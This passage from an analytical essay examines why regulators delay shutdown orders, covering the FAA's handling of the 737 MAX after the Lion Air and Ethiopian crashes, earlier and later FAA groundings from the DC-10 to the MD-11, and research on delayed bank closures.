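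By December the FAA also had evidence against its assumption, because one of the two crews known to have faced an MCAS failure had crashed. Those crews had not read the directive, so their record was a poor guide to how informed pilots would do, and two cases are very few. But one failure in two should still have made anyone doubt a failure rate of 1 per cent. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review ordered by Congress, found that neither the TARAM handbook nor the related FAA order explained how to account for uncertainty when making a decision. It suggested the NRC's probabilistic risk analysis as a model. That method is more thorough, but at Davis-Besse it had also depended on a number whose origin nobody could agree on.

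### The FAA's reasons for not grounding the MAX in 2018

FAA officials have given several reasons for leaving the aircraft in service, mainly that they trusted pilots. They believed the directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that flight deck design had always relied on pilots to intervene. When asked, he said it had not troubled him to learn, after Lion Air, that MCAS depended on a single sensor and that nobody had assessed the risk of its redesign.

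Dickson gave another reason at a December 2019 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). He said that after Lion Air "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. He also said the FAA had seen problems with the aircraft's maintenance and the crew's performance, and that the crash would not have happened if any of these had gone differently. But in written answers after the hearing, he acknowledged that the FAA had known a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. When the agency issued the directive, it was still uncertain about the full cause of the crash, but it knew enough about the defect to have already decided that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS.

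According to FlightGlobal, Dickson told CNBC that the FAA had used the TARAM analysis to decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS. Boeing defended the result by saying that its own TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that an FAA review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the software was ready. But that agreement would be weak support for the result if both analyses assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

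It is unclear whether the FAA's leaders even considered the forecast. The review board in Seattle saw it on 11 December. Bahrami said that he knew how TARAM worked but not the details of this analysis. On 14 February 2019 he briefed Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who led the House committee and its aviation panel, and FAA officials described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Anyone who had understood the forecast would have found that hard to believe, because it predicted repeated MCAS failures. The FAA refused to tell the committee who had seen it.

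The FAA could also have done more without grounding the MAX. It could have named MCAS, required pilots to practise the failure in a simulator, or stopped Boeing delivering more aircraft with the old software. On 30 January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots moving to the MAX need only read about MCAS. An FAA training official replied on 1 March that this might not be enough, but agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulators in Miami on 13 March. By then the six weeks Boeing had mentioned in November had passed, and the new software still wasn't ready.

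### 10 to 13 March 2019

**Sunday 10 March.** Flight 302 crashed at 8:44 a.m. local time, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in clear weather.

On **Monday 11 March**, China grounded its 737 MAX fleet. The FAA received preliminary data on the flight and started to study it, but notified foreign authorities that it had no data from which "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". According to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), issued nine days later, the Monday notice also described the flight control changes Boeing was developing in response to the Lion Air crash. That same day, an FAA employee opened and printed a draft review of how the agency had approved MCAS. The draft, finished in February, found no breach of the rules.

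By the end of Tuesday 12 March, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Oman and Mongolia had joined China in suspending 737 MAX flights, and the European Union's aviation agency had suspended them across the EU. Airlines in several other countries, including Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, stopped flying the aircraft voluntarily. At 6:10 p.m. that day in Washington, Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft. He added that no foreign authority had given the FAA data that would justify doing so.

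On the morning of Wednesday 13 March, Canada grounded the aircraft, citing satellite tracking of the flight. Boeing asked for an urgent call with Bahrami. Its staff overlaid the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft on a screen and explained how similar they were. They also reported that investigators at the crash site had found a flap actuator, the device that moves a wing flap, in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so it could have been active. Bahrami told House investigators that he then walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon, and the FAA confirmed it at 3:00 p.m., less than 21 hours after Elwell had found no basis for it.

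The order covered every MAX in the United States and every one that American airlines operated. Aircraft already in the air could complete their flights, and airlines could later apply to move empty ones for storage or repair. The FAA cited only "some similarities" between the two accidents and the possibility that they had the same cause. It did not claim to know why flight 302 had crashed.

The emergency statute requires only that modest finding. Engineers and foreign regulators had suspected a shared cause since Sunday or Monday. Elwell's statement on Tuesday makes sense only if the FAA wanted stronger evidence than the law required, as the NRC had at Davis-Besse. The agency's internal process didn't require stronger evidence either. The National Academies explained that if a quick, qualitative review finds an urgent danger, the FAA can act first and complete the full analysis later.

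After two crashes of a new aircraft in less than five months, the foreign regulators wanted a reason to let it fly, rather than a reason to ground it. But they are an imperfect comparison for the FAA, because none of them had been the first to certify the MAX, and a grounding in Europe or China did not harm a domestic manufacturer. Each grounding also made the next one easier to defend, and left the FAA more exposed to blame if a third crash happened in the United States.

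### The engineers who recommended grounding

In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, published a review of those three days. Investigators found that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the MAX because the crashes looked alike to them. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that managers in Seattle and officials at headquarters decided to wait for more detailed data.

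One engineer drafted an estimate that the risk was more than 13 times what the relevant FAA guideline allowed. NBC San Diego reported that one FAA official took this to mean a one-in-four chance of another crash within 60 days if nothing changed. The engineer's ratio can't be compared with the 0.02 limit that the agency applied in December, because the FAA has separate guidelines for different kinds of risk.

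If that figure was for the worldwide fleet of 387, it implies about 1.75 crashes a year, more than 40 times the December forecast. If MCAS failed as often as the FAA apparently estimated in December, the figure would mean that roughly four in ten crews could not recover from a failure. The engineer may have calculated the number differently, but it is close to what the three known failures would suggest.

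Managers never reviewed the estimate, and the engineer did not finish it because the flight data lacked detail. But in December 2019 the FAA told FlightGlobal that a TARAM analysis "completed on 12 March" had supported the decision to ground the aircraft. Either a second analysis existed, or the FAA described an unfinished draft as complete. If a finished analysis did support a grounding on 12 March, it is harder to explain why Elwell found no basis for one that evening.

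The inspector general also found good reasons to hesitate. The first flight data were too crude to compare properly with the detailed record of the Lion Air crash. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, officials were also receiving information about the aircraft's configuration which suggested that the accident "might not be related to MCAS". That information presumably concerned the flaps. If so, investigators removed the main evidence against a shared cause when they found the actuator in the wreckage.

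CNN's headline about the review was that FAA headquarters had overridden its own engineers, while AVweb presented the delay as a wait for better data. Both descriptions fit the findings, although managers in Seattle had also declined to act. The inspector general concluded that the decision "aligned with its typical processes" but called those processes outdated. The FAA had not revised its guidance on assessing risk after an accident for more than ten years, had little data on how pilots respond to unusual failures, and trained its engineers inconsistently.

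Judged only by the risk it added, the delay in March was a small mistake. U.S. airlines operated 74 of the 387 aircraft. At the engineer's rate, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that one of the 74 would crash in the three and a half days between the Ethiopian accident and the order.

The FAA was also expecting news but, as in the earlier reactor example, expected news justifies waiting only when a stop has a large up-front cost. An airline can return a parked aircraft to service quickly, and most of the cost of a short grounding builds up day by day. The FAA could have grounded the fleet on Monday and let it fly again on Thursday if the wreckage had pointed to a different cause. On Tuesday evening it could not know that the decisive evidence would arrive the next morning, and Elwell's statement set no date by which the FAA would act without it. At the engineer's crash rate, waiting two months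 would have meant about one chance in 20 of a crash among the American aircraft alone.

### What the grounding cost

The FAA approved the redesigned aircraft on 18 November 2020, just over 20 months after the grounding order. In January 2020 Boeing had estimated the total cost of the grounding at about $18.6 billion. About $8.3 billion of this was compensation for airlines, and most of the rest was the cost of slowing or halting production. The estimate excludes any losses to airlines and suppliers that Boeing did not compensate.

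The grounding lasted longer than expected. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limited how far MCAS can tilt the stabiliser. These changes addressed the problem behind the two crashes, but engineers kept finding others. In January 2020 the updated flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly. In April Boeing announced two more software faults, one of which could have caused a runaway stabiliser even if MCAS was not involved. As at Peach Bottom, the shutdown began with one fault, but the regulator had to be satisfied about several before operations could resume.

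Given the bill, it is also doubtful that flying on was good for Boeing. If the FAA had grounded the MAX in December 2018 for the eight months it expected the fix to take, the grounding would have cost about $7.4 billion at the same average cost per month. Flying on risked a second crash and the $18.6 billion in costs that followed. On those figures, and leaving out the deaths, an early grounding would have been cheaper for Boeing if the chance of a second crash was above 40 per cent, which it would have been if about one crew in five failed to recover control of the plane.

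These figures are rough, and an early grounding might also have uncovered the other problems and lasted much longer than eight months. But the figures show that Boeing's financial interest depended on the same doubtful assumption about crews as the FAA's safety decision. If 99 crews in 100 would cope, grounding the aircraft looked like an expensive overreaction to a 3 per cent risk. With realistic doubt about the crews, a company concerned only with its own finances might have wanted to ground it.

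### Waiting for data, or protecting Boeing

The House committee concluded that the FAA suffered from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it oversees. Its best examples concern approving aircraft, not grounding them. At the December 2019 hearing, DeFazio said a single manager had overruled 14 FAA specialists and reviewers who wanted Boeing to move or better protect the MAX's rudder controls. He said a local manager had also overruled safety analysts when Boeing removed lightning protection from its 787. Dickson replied that such managers are experts themselves and may take a broader view. These cases show that some managers sided with Boeing against their own staff, but they don't explain why officials kept the MAX flying.

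Bahrami's career gave critics another reason for suspicion. From 2013 to 2017, between two periods at the FAA, he was a vice president of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group in which Boeing executives hold leading positions. He told investigators that he could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes. But in January 2019 Beth Pasztor, a Boeing vice president for safety, had emailed him to ask for a few minutes to discuss Lion Air, and they had arranged a call for the next day. The committee could not establish whether the call took place.

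American newspapers reported at the time that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, telephoned President Trump on 12 March and told him that the MAX was safe. The call is the clearest evidence of political pressure in the case, but nothing made public shows that Trump passed the message on to the FAA. If he did, it had little lasting effect, because he announced the grounding the next day.

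The events of 13 March suggest that Bahrami was not shielding the company. He asked for the grounding as soon as he had seen the evidence, which Boeing itself had brought him. The inspector general's investigators read the FAA's e-mails from those days and found that they supported the officials' explanation. Their conclusion deserves some weight, though the Senate Commerce Committee found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed an inspector general's review of the crashes.

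The evidence better supports the explanation that the FAA delayed in March because it was waiting for data. That doesn't fully clear the agency, because officials decided how much data to demand, and they demanded more than the law or their own process required and more than most other regulators did. Waiting for certainty can protect a manufacturer even if nobody intends it to.

There is less evidence about the first decision. At Davis-Besse, Samuel Collins told investigators that the NRC should consider the "business case". No FAA official has said anything similar about the MAX, and neither the forecast nor the officials' later explanations refer to the cost of a grounding. But the FAA refused to give the House committee its internal communications about the forecast, and declined to discuss the forecast even with the National Academies' reviewers. The lack of evidence about economic motives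 is therefore a weaker reason to rule them out than it would be if the FAA had released its records.

Reputation is at least as plausible a motive as money. In Boot and Thakor's model, a regulator delays closing a bank because the closure would reveal its own poor monitoring. The FAA had certified the MAX less than two years before the Lion Air crash, and had allowed Boeing to remove MCAS from the manual. Grounding the plane in December 2018 would have come close to admitting that both decisions were wrong. The House committee thought that Boeing and the FAA were both more intent on justifying earlier mistakes than on confronting the danger. The draft review of February 2019 is consistent with that, since it reported nothing that required correction in a system that had just contributed to 189 deaths.

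Economic pressure may have had most of its effect years before the decisions to keep flying. Boeing designed MCAS partly so that airlines could avoid the expense of retraining pilots, and it kept the system out of the manual. Those choices made crews less likely to be able to manage an MCAS failure, which FAA officials later had to assess.

The inspector general made seven recommendations in 2023, and the FAA accepted them all, according to HSToday. The first was that the FAA document how it makes key safety decisions, such as whether to ground a plane. Meserve had given the NRC's staff a similar instruction twenty years earlier, after Davis-Besse.

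## Other FAA groundings from 1972 to 2025

Five other cases since 1972 help to show whether the FAA's slowness over the 737 MAX was typical of the agency or peculiar to that aircraft. In the fastest case, the FAA grounded an aircraft on the day of an incident. In the slowest, it took almost 21 months to require a repair, and 346 people died in the meantime.

### The DC-10 cargo door, 1972 to 1974

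On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10, a wide-body jet made by McDonnell Douglas, lost its rear cargo door at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Aircraft doors usually open inwards, so the pressure inside helps keep them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards to save space, and only their latches held them against the pressure. When the door came off, the air in the hold escaped, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke the floor, which carried cables to the tail and one engine. The pilots lost the use of the rudder but landed at Detroit with all 67 people alive.

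The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, soon understood the failure. A ground worker could not close the door's handle normally, so he pushed it with his knee. The latches had not fully closed and their locking pins were not in place, but the mechanism bent enough for the handle to close anyway. This probably also switched off the cockpit warning light. About 120 pounds of force was enough to close the handle, according to the NTSB's *Explosive decompression, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973).

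On 6 July the NTSB recommended a door lock that would close only if its pins were engaged, and floor vents so that the floor would not collapse if a door came off. FAA head John Shaffer replied the next day that airlines were already checking the doors and would modify them within 300 flying hours. He added that full venting might not be feasible.

The FAA's western office had meanwhile begun drafting an airworthiness directive, which would have made changes to the door compulsory. Shaffer stopped it by making a personal deal with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). The company would instead issue service bulletins, which airlines were free to ignore. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* called this "a gentleman's agreement", and the FAA now describes it as unprecedented for such an urgent problem. The directive would not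 have grounded the DC-10, so the FAA was declining to use a much milder and cheaper power than a summary shutdown order.

Shaffer later argued that a bulletin worked as well as a directive. The aircraft in the Windsor accident had flown about 6.7 hours a day since delivery, and at that rate 300 hours takes roughly six and a half weeks. But Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported that a House subcommittee found several aircraft still lacked the changes eight months after the bulletin.

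On 3 March 1974, the same door burst open on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 about ten minutes after it left Paris. The floor carried more weight than at Windsor, and when it collapsed the pilots could not regain control. All 346 people on board died, the most in any air crash until then. Three days later, the FAA issued a directive that made the 1972 bulletins compulsory. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) confirms the date. The FAA required the repairs 632 days after the Windsor accident, although the manufacturer had designed them within weeks.

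The FAA considers it unclear whether a directive in 1972 would have prevented the crash of the Turkish aircraft. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that its workers had made all the changes before delivery, and three inspectors had signed for them, but one change had not been made. Inspectors who wrongly signed for voluntary changes could have done the same for compulsory ones, although the FAA would have supervised compliance with a directive.

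Stronger floors or better vents could have saved the aircraft even with a faulty door. But when the FAA required them in July 1975, it gave airlines until the end of 1977 to comply. On the same timetable, a directive issued in July 1972 would have given them until about the end of 1974, after the Paris crash. The agreement removed a good chance of preventing the crash, but nobody can show that the agreement caused it.

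Investigators learned more about the manufacturer's motives than about Shaffer's. According to the FAA's account of the crash, McDonnell Douglas was competing with Boeing and Lockheed in a market that many thought too small for three wide-body jets, and the door problem could have hurt sales. The company gave no official explanation, but Time suggested that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft, and reported that it had asked in its bulletin for less fundamental changes than the NTSB wanted. Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which built the DC-10's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas, warned his managers in June 1972 that cargo doors would open again and destroy aircraft. His warning led to no changes, partly because Convair feared having to pay for them.

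Shaffer may have believed that a bulletin was enough, and none of this proves that he was trying to protect the company's sales. The French commission that investigated the crash did not accuse him of a financial motive, but it recommended that authorities use compulsory directives whenever safety is at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

### The DC-10 grounding of 1979

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of another American Airlines DC-10 tore off during takeoff from Chicago, along with the pylon attaching it to the wing. The damage cut hydraulic lines, and the left wing's slats retracted, reducing its lift at low speed. NTSB (1979) found that the wing then stalled and the aircraft rolled into the ground. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

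This time the FAA acted within three days. On 28 May it grounded the 138 DC-10s operated by U.S. airlines until each had passed a pylon inspection. The inspections revealed dangerous defects, so the next day the FAA required more thorough inspections. Airlines completed these quickly and returned the aircraft to service. *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus, 2023), an official FAA history, describes what followed almost hour by hour.

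Investigators had begun to suspect a maintenance shortcut. McDonnell Douglas told airlines to remove the engine before the pylon, but some mechanics took both off together with a forklift, which could crack the pylon when they put it back. On 4 June the FAA ordered another inspection of any aircraft whose pylon had been removed and refitted since the last inspection.

On 4 June the Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold flight insurance and memberships to travellers, asked a federal judge, George Hart, to have every DC-10 grounded until investigators knew why the engine had come off. He refused because the effect on air travellers would be "absolutely tremendous". The association then went to another judge, Aubrey Robinson, who on 5 June ordered the FAA to ground the aircraft that night. He said passengers could suffer irreparable harm, while "all the airlines lose is money".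 Hart had counted the disruption to passengers as a reason against the grounding, whereas Robinson counted only the airlines' losses and gave them little weight against lives.

The FAA spent the day fighting Robinson's order. Kraus writes that Robinson rescinded it at 9:30 p.m., while Time reported that he only postponed it until a hearing the next day. Time's version fits better with a July newspaper report, *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*, which said the FAA still had to give Robinson 24 hours to review its findings before flights could resume.

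At about 11 p.m. FAA officials learned that American Airlines had found cracks in the pylon mountings of two more DC-10s that had passed inspection. The officials thought the forklift method had not caused these cracks. They called the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, in London, and he agreed that he had no choice. Early on 6 June, 12 days after the crash, the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the approval of its design, which grounded all U.S. DC-10s indefinitely.

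The cracks seem to have mattered more than the lawsuit, because the FAA was still resisting the judge when it heard about them. But the lawsuit may have made waiting harder. If Robinson had merely postponed his order, the agency would have had to defend the DC-10 in court the next day despite new evidence that its inspections had missed cracks. The FAA also worried that its grounding order would be challenged. Its spokesman, Jerome Doolittle, said officials wanted to be "damn sure" no court could overturn it, but they drafted it in only a few hours.

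The FAA was wrong about what caused the new cracks. *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (Robb, 1981), a federal appeals court opinion, records that the agency later decided faulty maintenance had caused them after all. The FAA still had a good reason to ground the fleet. It had let the DC-10 fly because it trusted inspections to find damaged pylons, and two damaged aircraft had just passed them.

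The grounding lasted 37 days. Airlines challenged the suspension before William Fowler, an administrative judge who heard appeals against the FAA. He ruled that he would lift it within 48 hours unless the agency appealed successfully. The FAA said it would appeal, according to the newspaper report *Blow to DC10 hopes*, and kept the aircraft on the ground under a separate order. The agency ended both the suspension and the separate order on 13 July.

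That separate order also barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace. European authorities agreed on their own inspections and let their aircraft fly again from 19 June, but the FAA kept its ban for more than three weeks after that. Robb's court found the ban unlawful because a treaty required the United States to accept other countries' certificates if they met minimum international standards. As in the Biblis case, the court later ruled against an emergency order without deciding whether the danger had justified it.

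European regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did, but in 1979 the FAA was stricter than European regulators about the DC-10, which was also American. Loyalty to a domestic manufacturer may influence the FAA, but it doesn't always decide the outcome.

Critics attacked Bond both for grounding the planes and for taking too long to do it. McDonnell Douglas called the grounding "extreme and unwarranted", according to Time, and newspapers accused the agency of overreacting. The passengers' association told a House subcommittee that Bond should lose his job for the delay, according to The Press' *DC10 pylons 'the same'* (1979). The subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, said the FAA should have investigated four years earlier, when it first learned of cracks in the pylons. Bond said he had acted on what he knew each day, but admitted that he would have acted differently if he had known at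 the start what he knew by 6 June.

### Three quicker orders

**Boeing 787, 2013.** On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston. The FAA announced a review of the aircraft's design and of how the agency had approved it, but let 787s keep flying. On 16 January, another battery failed during an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan. All Nippon and Japan Airlines stopped flying their 787s, as *FAA grounds Boeing 787s* (2013) reported, and the FAA grounded US-operated 787s the same day.

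According to CAPA's *FAA supersedes existing airworthiness directive for 787-8 aircraft*, the order applied directly to only six American aircraft. Worldwide, about 50 Boeing 787s were in service, nearly half of them with the two Japanese airlines. Nobody knew why the batteries had failed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) required airlines to modify the battery system or take other approved action, although no approved method existed yet. A columnist for the aviation magazine AIN agreed with the grounding but objected to the FAA requiring a repair without specifying one. A new directive, effective on 26 April, required changes to make battery failures rarer and to contain the heat and smoke if one occurred.

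**Boeing 737-9, 2024.** On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the 737 MAX, soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Alaska Airlines grounded its 65 aircraft of the type that night. The next day, before investigators knew why the plug had come out, the FAA grounded every 737-9 with the same plug, about 171 worldwide. In February the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place appeared to have been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory.

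**MD-11, 2025.** On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, killing at least 14 people. Its left engine and pylon had come off, as in the 1979 Chicago crash of a DC-10, the model from which the MD-11 was developed. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s on Boeing's recommendation. On 8 November the FAA grounded the type until airlines had inspected each aircraft and made any necessary repairs.

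FedEx had 28 MD-11s, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*, and UPS had about as many. These were a small share of either company's cargo fleet, according to OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025). The FAA did not know why the engine had detached, but it judged that the same danger was likely to exist in other MD-11s. Six days later it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10 because their pylons had a similar design, as AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reported. The following April, Morgan McGarvey, a congressman from Louisville, wrote to the head of the FAA asking it to ground the MD-11 permanently (McGarvey, 2026).

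| Case | Days from first incident to order | Aircraft affected | Who moved first | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 door (repairs only) | 632, or 3 after the Paris crash | 128 worldwide in 1974 | Nobody stopped flying | How the latches failed |
| DC-10 pylon, 1979 | 3 to a short grounding, 12 to an indefinite one | 138 American, 137 foreign | The FAA, hours after resisting a court order | Pylons had cracks, but it misjudged the cause |
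| 787, 2013 | 9, or the same day as the second incident | 6 American, about 50 worldwide | Two Japanese airlines | Batteries had failed, but not why |
| 737-9, 2024 | 1 | About 171 worldwide | Alaska Airlines | A panel had come out, but not why |
| MD-11, 2025 | 4 | 28 at FedEx, about as many at UPS | UPS and FedEx | An engine and pylon had come off, but not why |

### Did the FAA learn from 2019?

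The FAA did not become consistently faster at grounding aircraft after the MAX crashes. It grounded the 787 on the day of the second battery failure, six years before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. It took three days to ground the MAX after that crash, and four days to ground the MD-11 in 2025. Its responses to a first warning varied more. After Windsor it let the manufacturer recommend repairs, after the Boston fire it began a review, and after the Lion Air crash it issued instructions to pilots. The best evidence in this record that it had learned something is that in 2024 it grounded 737 MAX 9s within about a day of a single accident that killed nobody.

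Even that case has other explanations. The FAA expected inspections to take four to eight hours per aircraft, so the order looked cheap when officials issued it. The grounding lasted almost three weeks, mainly because the agency wanted better inspection instructions. Officials had also been harshly criticised over an earlier version of the same aircraft. By 2024 they may have been better at judging danger, or more afraid of being blamed for another crash.

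Fleet size explains less about how quickly the FAA grounds aircraft than one might expect. U.S. airlines had about 144 of the 737-9s that the FAA grounded in 2024, nearly twice as many aircraft as they had to park in 2019. The FAA also grounded 138 DC-10s within three days in 1979.

A visible defect isn't enough to make the FAA act either. In 1972 the NTSB could show exactly how the cargo door had failed, yet the FAA did not require a repair. In 2013, 2024 and 2025 the FAA grounded aircraft without knowing the cause, because it could name the part that had failed. In March 2019 it wanted much more evidence than that.

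The length of the expected stop seems to matter more. In May 1979, and again in 2024 and 2025, airlines could hope to inspect an aircraft and fly it again soon. No inspection could have cleared a 737 MAX in 2018, because the whole fleet needed new software. The 787 also had no ready repair, but grounding six aircraft cost American airlines little. Over the 100 days until the new directive took effect, the 787 grounding took about 600 aircraft-days out of service, compared with roughly 5,100 for the American DC-10s in 1979. Boeing had far more at stake than the airlines, so this comparison understates the total cost.

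Airlines had also made the three later orders easier by grounding their own aircraft first. Once an airline has done so, an order adds little to its losses, and the airline can hardly accuse the regulator of overreacting. In March 2019, by contrast, U.S. airlines were still flying the MAX when the FAA grounded it. However, airlines may ground their aircraft because they expect an order.

An earlier attempt by the FAA to learn from delay had only partly succeeded. In April 1974 its new head, Alexander Butterfield, promised to issue a directive whenever an unsafe aircraft needed a design change. But in 1987 a cargo door opened on a Pan Am Boeing 747, and in February 1989 another opened on a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu, throwing nine passengers to their deaths. The NTSB listed Boeing's and the FAA's failure to act promptly after the first incident among the contributing causes, according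 to FAA's *Boeing 747-122*. The FAA did not review the cargo doors on other airliners until after the Honolulu accident and another fatal accident in March 1989.

The 747 case also shows why the table can't establish how often the FAA delays. The table includes well-known groundings and one notorious failure to order repairs, but defects that the FAA tolerated without a crash are much harder to find. The orders of 2024 and 2025 also don't show how the FAA would now handle a case as hard as the MAX was in 2018.

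## Bank closures: delay measured over many cases, and fixed triggers as a remedy

Governments close failing banks far more often than they stop reactors or ground aircraft, so economists can measure delay across hundreds of cases. In the United States, a supervisor closes the bank and hands it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees customers' deposits. As with other summary shutdown orders, the owners lose control at once and can go to court only afterwards.

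Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, counted 557 failures of American commercial banks since 2000. All but 28 happened on a Friday, which the FDIC prefers because it then has the weekend to move the accounts to another bank. Between 1865 and 1935, mostly before federal deposit insurance existed, banks failed about equally often on every weekday, because depositors or owners usually determined the date. Officials now choose the date, so they can also delay the closure.

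Nobody can observe the right date for closing a bank, so researchers check whether closures depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as an approaching election or the choice of examiner. At Davis-Besse, nobody could test how the NRC would have decided if the shutdown had cost nothing. Researchers can come closer to such a test with banks, because there are enough of them to compare similar ones under different pressures.

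### What waiting costs

American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, had lent to home buyers for decades at fixed interest rates. When rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their mortgages earned, and many became insolvent, meaning that their debts exceeded the value of their assets. Regulators let many of them stay open for years, a practice called forbearance. This postponed the expense of covering depositors' losses, which the government had to pay as soon as it closed a thrift.

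The deposit insurer's loss usually grows while closure is delayed, because the owners of an insolvent bank have little left to lose and can gain from risky bets, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a bank owes $20 million more than it owns. If the supervisor closes it today, the insurer loses $20 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, its managers can stake $40 million on a coin toss. If they win, the owners have a bank worth $20 million and the insurer pays nothing. If they lose, the insurer must cover $60 million. The bet is fair, yet it raises the insurer's expected loss from $20 million to $30 million and gives the owners an expected gain of $10 million. The owners would accept much worse odds too, since the insurer pays if they lose.

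Politicians sometimes asked for the delay. In 1987 five US senators intervened in a federal investigation of Lincoln Savings and Loan, whose chairman, Charles Keating, had given them $1.3 million in political contributions (Liu and Ngo, 2013, *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*). Lincoln collapsed two years later, costing the government more than $3 billion.

Something similar happened in 2009, after AmTrust, a thrift in Cleveland, missed a deadline to raise new capital. The FDIC tried to seize it in January, but a congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure, and AmTrust stayed open until December. By then its equity had fallen by $667 million in a year, to $276 million, and the failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion. The delay can't have caused all of that decline, because loans to people who can no longer pay lose value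 whoever owns the bank. The FDIC would have inherited many of the same losses if it had seized the bank in January.

Forbearance can also help the local economy for a while. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compared American states where regulators were more lenient in the 1980s with states where they were stricter. In the lenient states, lending and property markets did better at first, then fell further after forbearance ended in 1989. The study estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990 to 1991. That is a bold conclusion to draw from differences between states, because a policy that shifts activity between states may have much less effect on the country as a whole.

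A natural experiment during the financial crisis of 2008 gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of strict supervision. Federal and state examiners took scheduled turns examining many smaller state-chartered banks. If state examiners had made the last visit before the crisis, the stricter federal examiners were due next, whatever the bank's condition. Correia and colleagues used this rotation to compare otherwise similar banks. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4 per cent of banks failed. It also brought closures forward by around a year, and the banks that failed cost the FDIC about 9 per cent less relative to their assets.

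Some of that saving may have come from strict examiners closing healthier banks, which leave smaller losses. Banks under strict supervision also lent less in every category, including business loans, which defaulted less often during the crisis. Some temporary forbearance can therefore be sensible in a crisis, according to the study. An official who waits may be protecting borrowers as well as avoiding blame.

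### Elections, weak banks and lenient examiners

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, tested whether politics affects when governments close banks. They followed the largest private banks in 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Of these 164 banks, governments took over or closed 40. Governments were much less likely to act before an election than after one, even after controlling for the state of the economy and the bank. But 40 failures is a small sample, and they all occurred in 12 countries, some during the Asian financial crisis.

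Liu and Ngo looked for the same pattern in the United States, where states elect governors in different years. This makes it easier to separate the effect of elections from that of national slumps. Using data that included 1,966 bank failures between 1976 and 2010, they estimated that a bank was about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor.

The effect is hard to see in the raw counts. From 1934 to 2012, 941 banks and thrifts failed in the twelve months before such an election and 963 in the twelve months after. Those totals include national banks and thrifts, whose charters the states don't control, and two crises produced most of the failures. The 45 per cent figure therefore depends on how well the model adjusts for charter type and the crises.

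Liu and Ngo also found that the effect more than doubled where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, while close elections made no clear difference. Governors may have delayed closures mainly where they had the power to, rather than where they most feared losing an election. An early twentieth-century reform that put previously independent bank regulators under governors supports this interpretation. In *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, Del Angel and Richardson (2022) found that bank failures declined during election campaigns after the reform.

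Regulators also seem to hesitate when many banks are in trouble together. In *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), Brown and Dinç returned to their 164 banks and measured the health of each country's other large banks by their capital (what a bank owns minus what it owes). Governments took over or closed surviving banks at a rate 15 to 40 per cent higher where the other banks were relatively healthy (at the 75th percentile) than where they were relatively weak (at the 25th). The comparison allows for the failing bank's own capital and income, banking crises and the possibility that some banks were too big to close.

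The effect was weaker where the government had a budget surplus or only a small deficit, which suggests that governments were partly trying to avoid the immediate expense. Fear that closing one bank would harm others would be a better reason to wait. Brown and Dinç found no sign that a bank's borrowing from other banks explained the delay, but they had only yearly accounts, which could miss the overnight loans that banks often make to each other. They also had no reliable data on milder interventions, such as emergency loans, so some governments that appeared to be waiting may have been supporting the bank.

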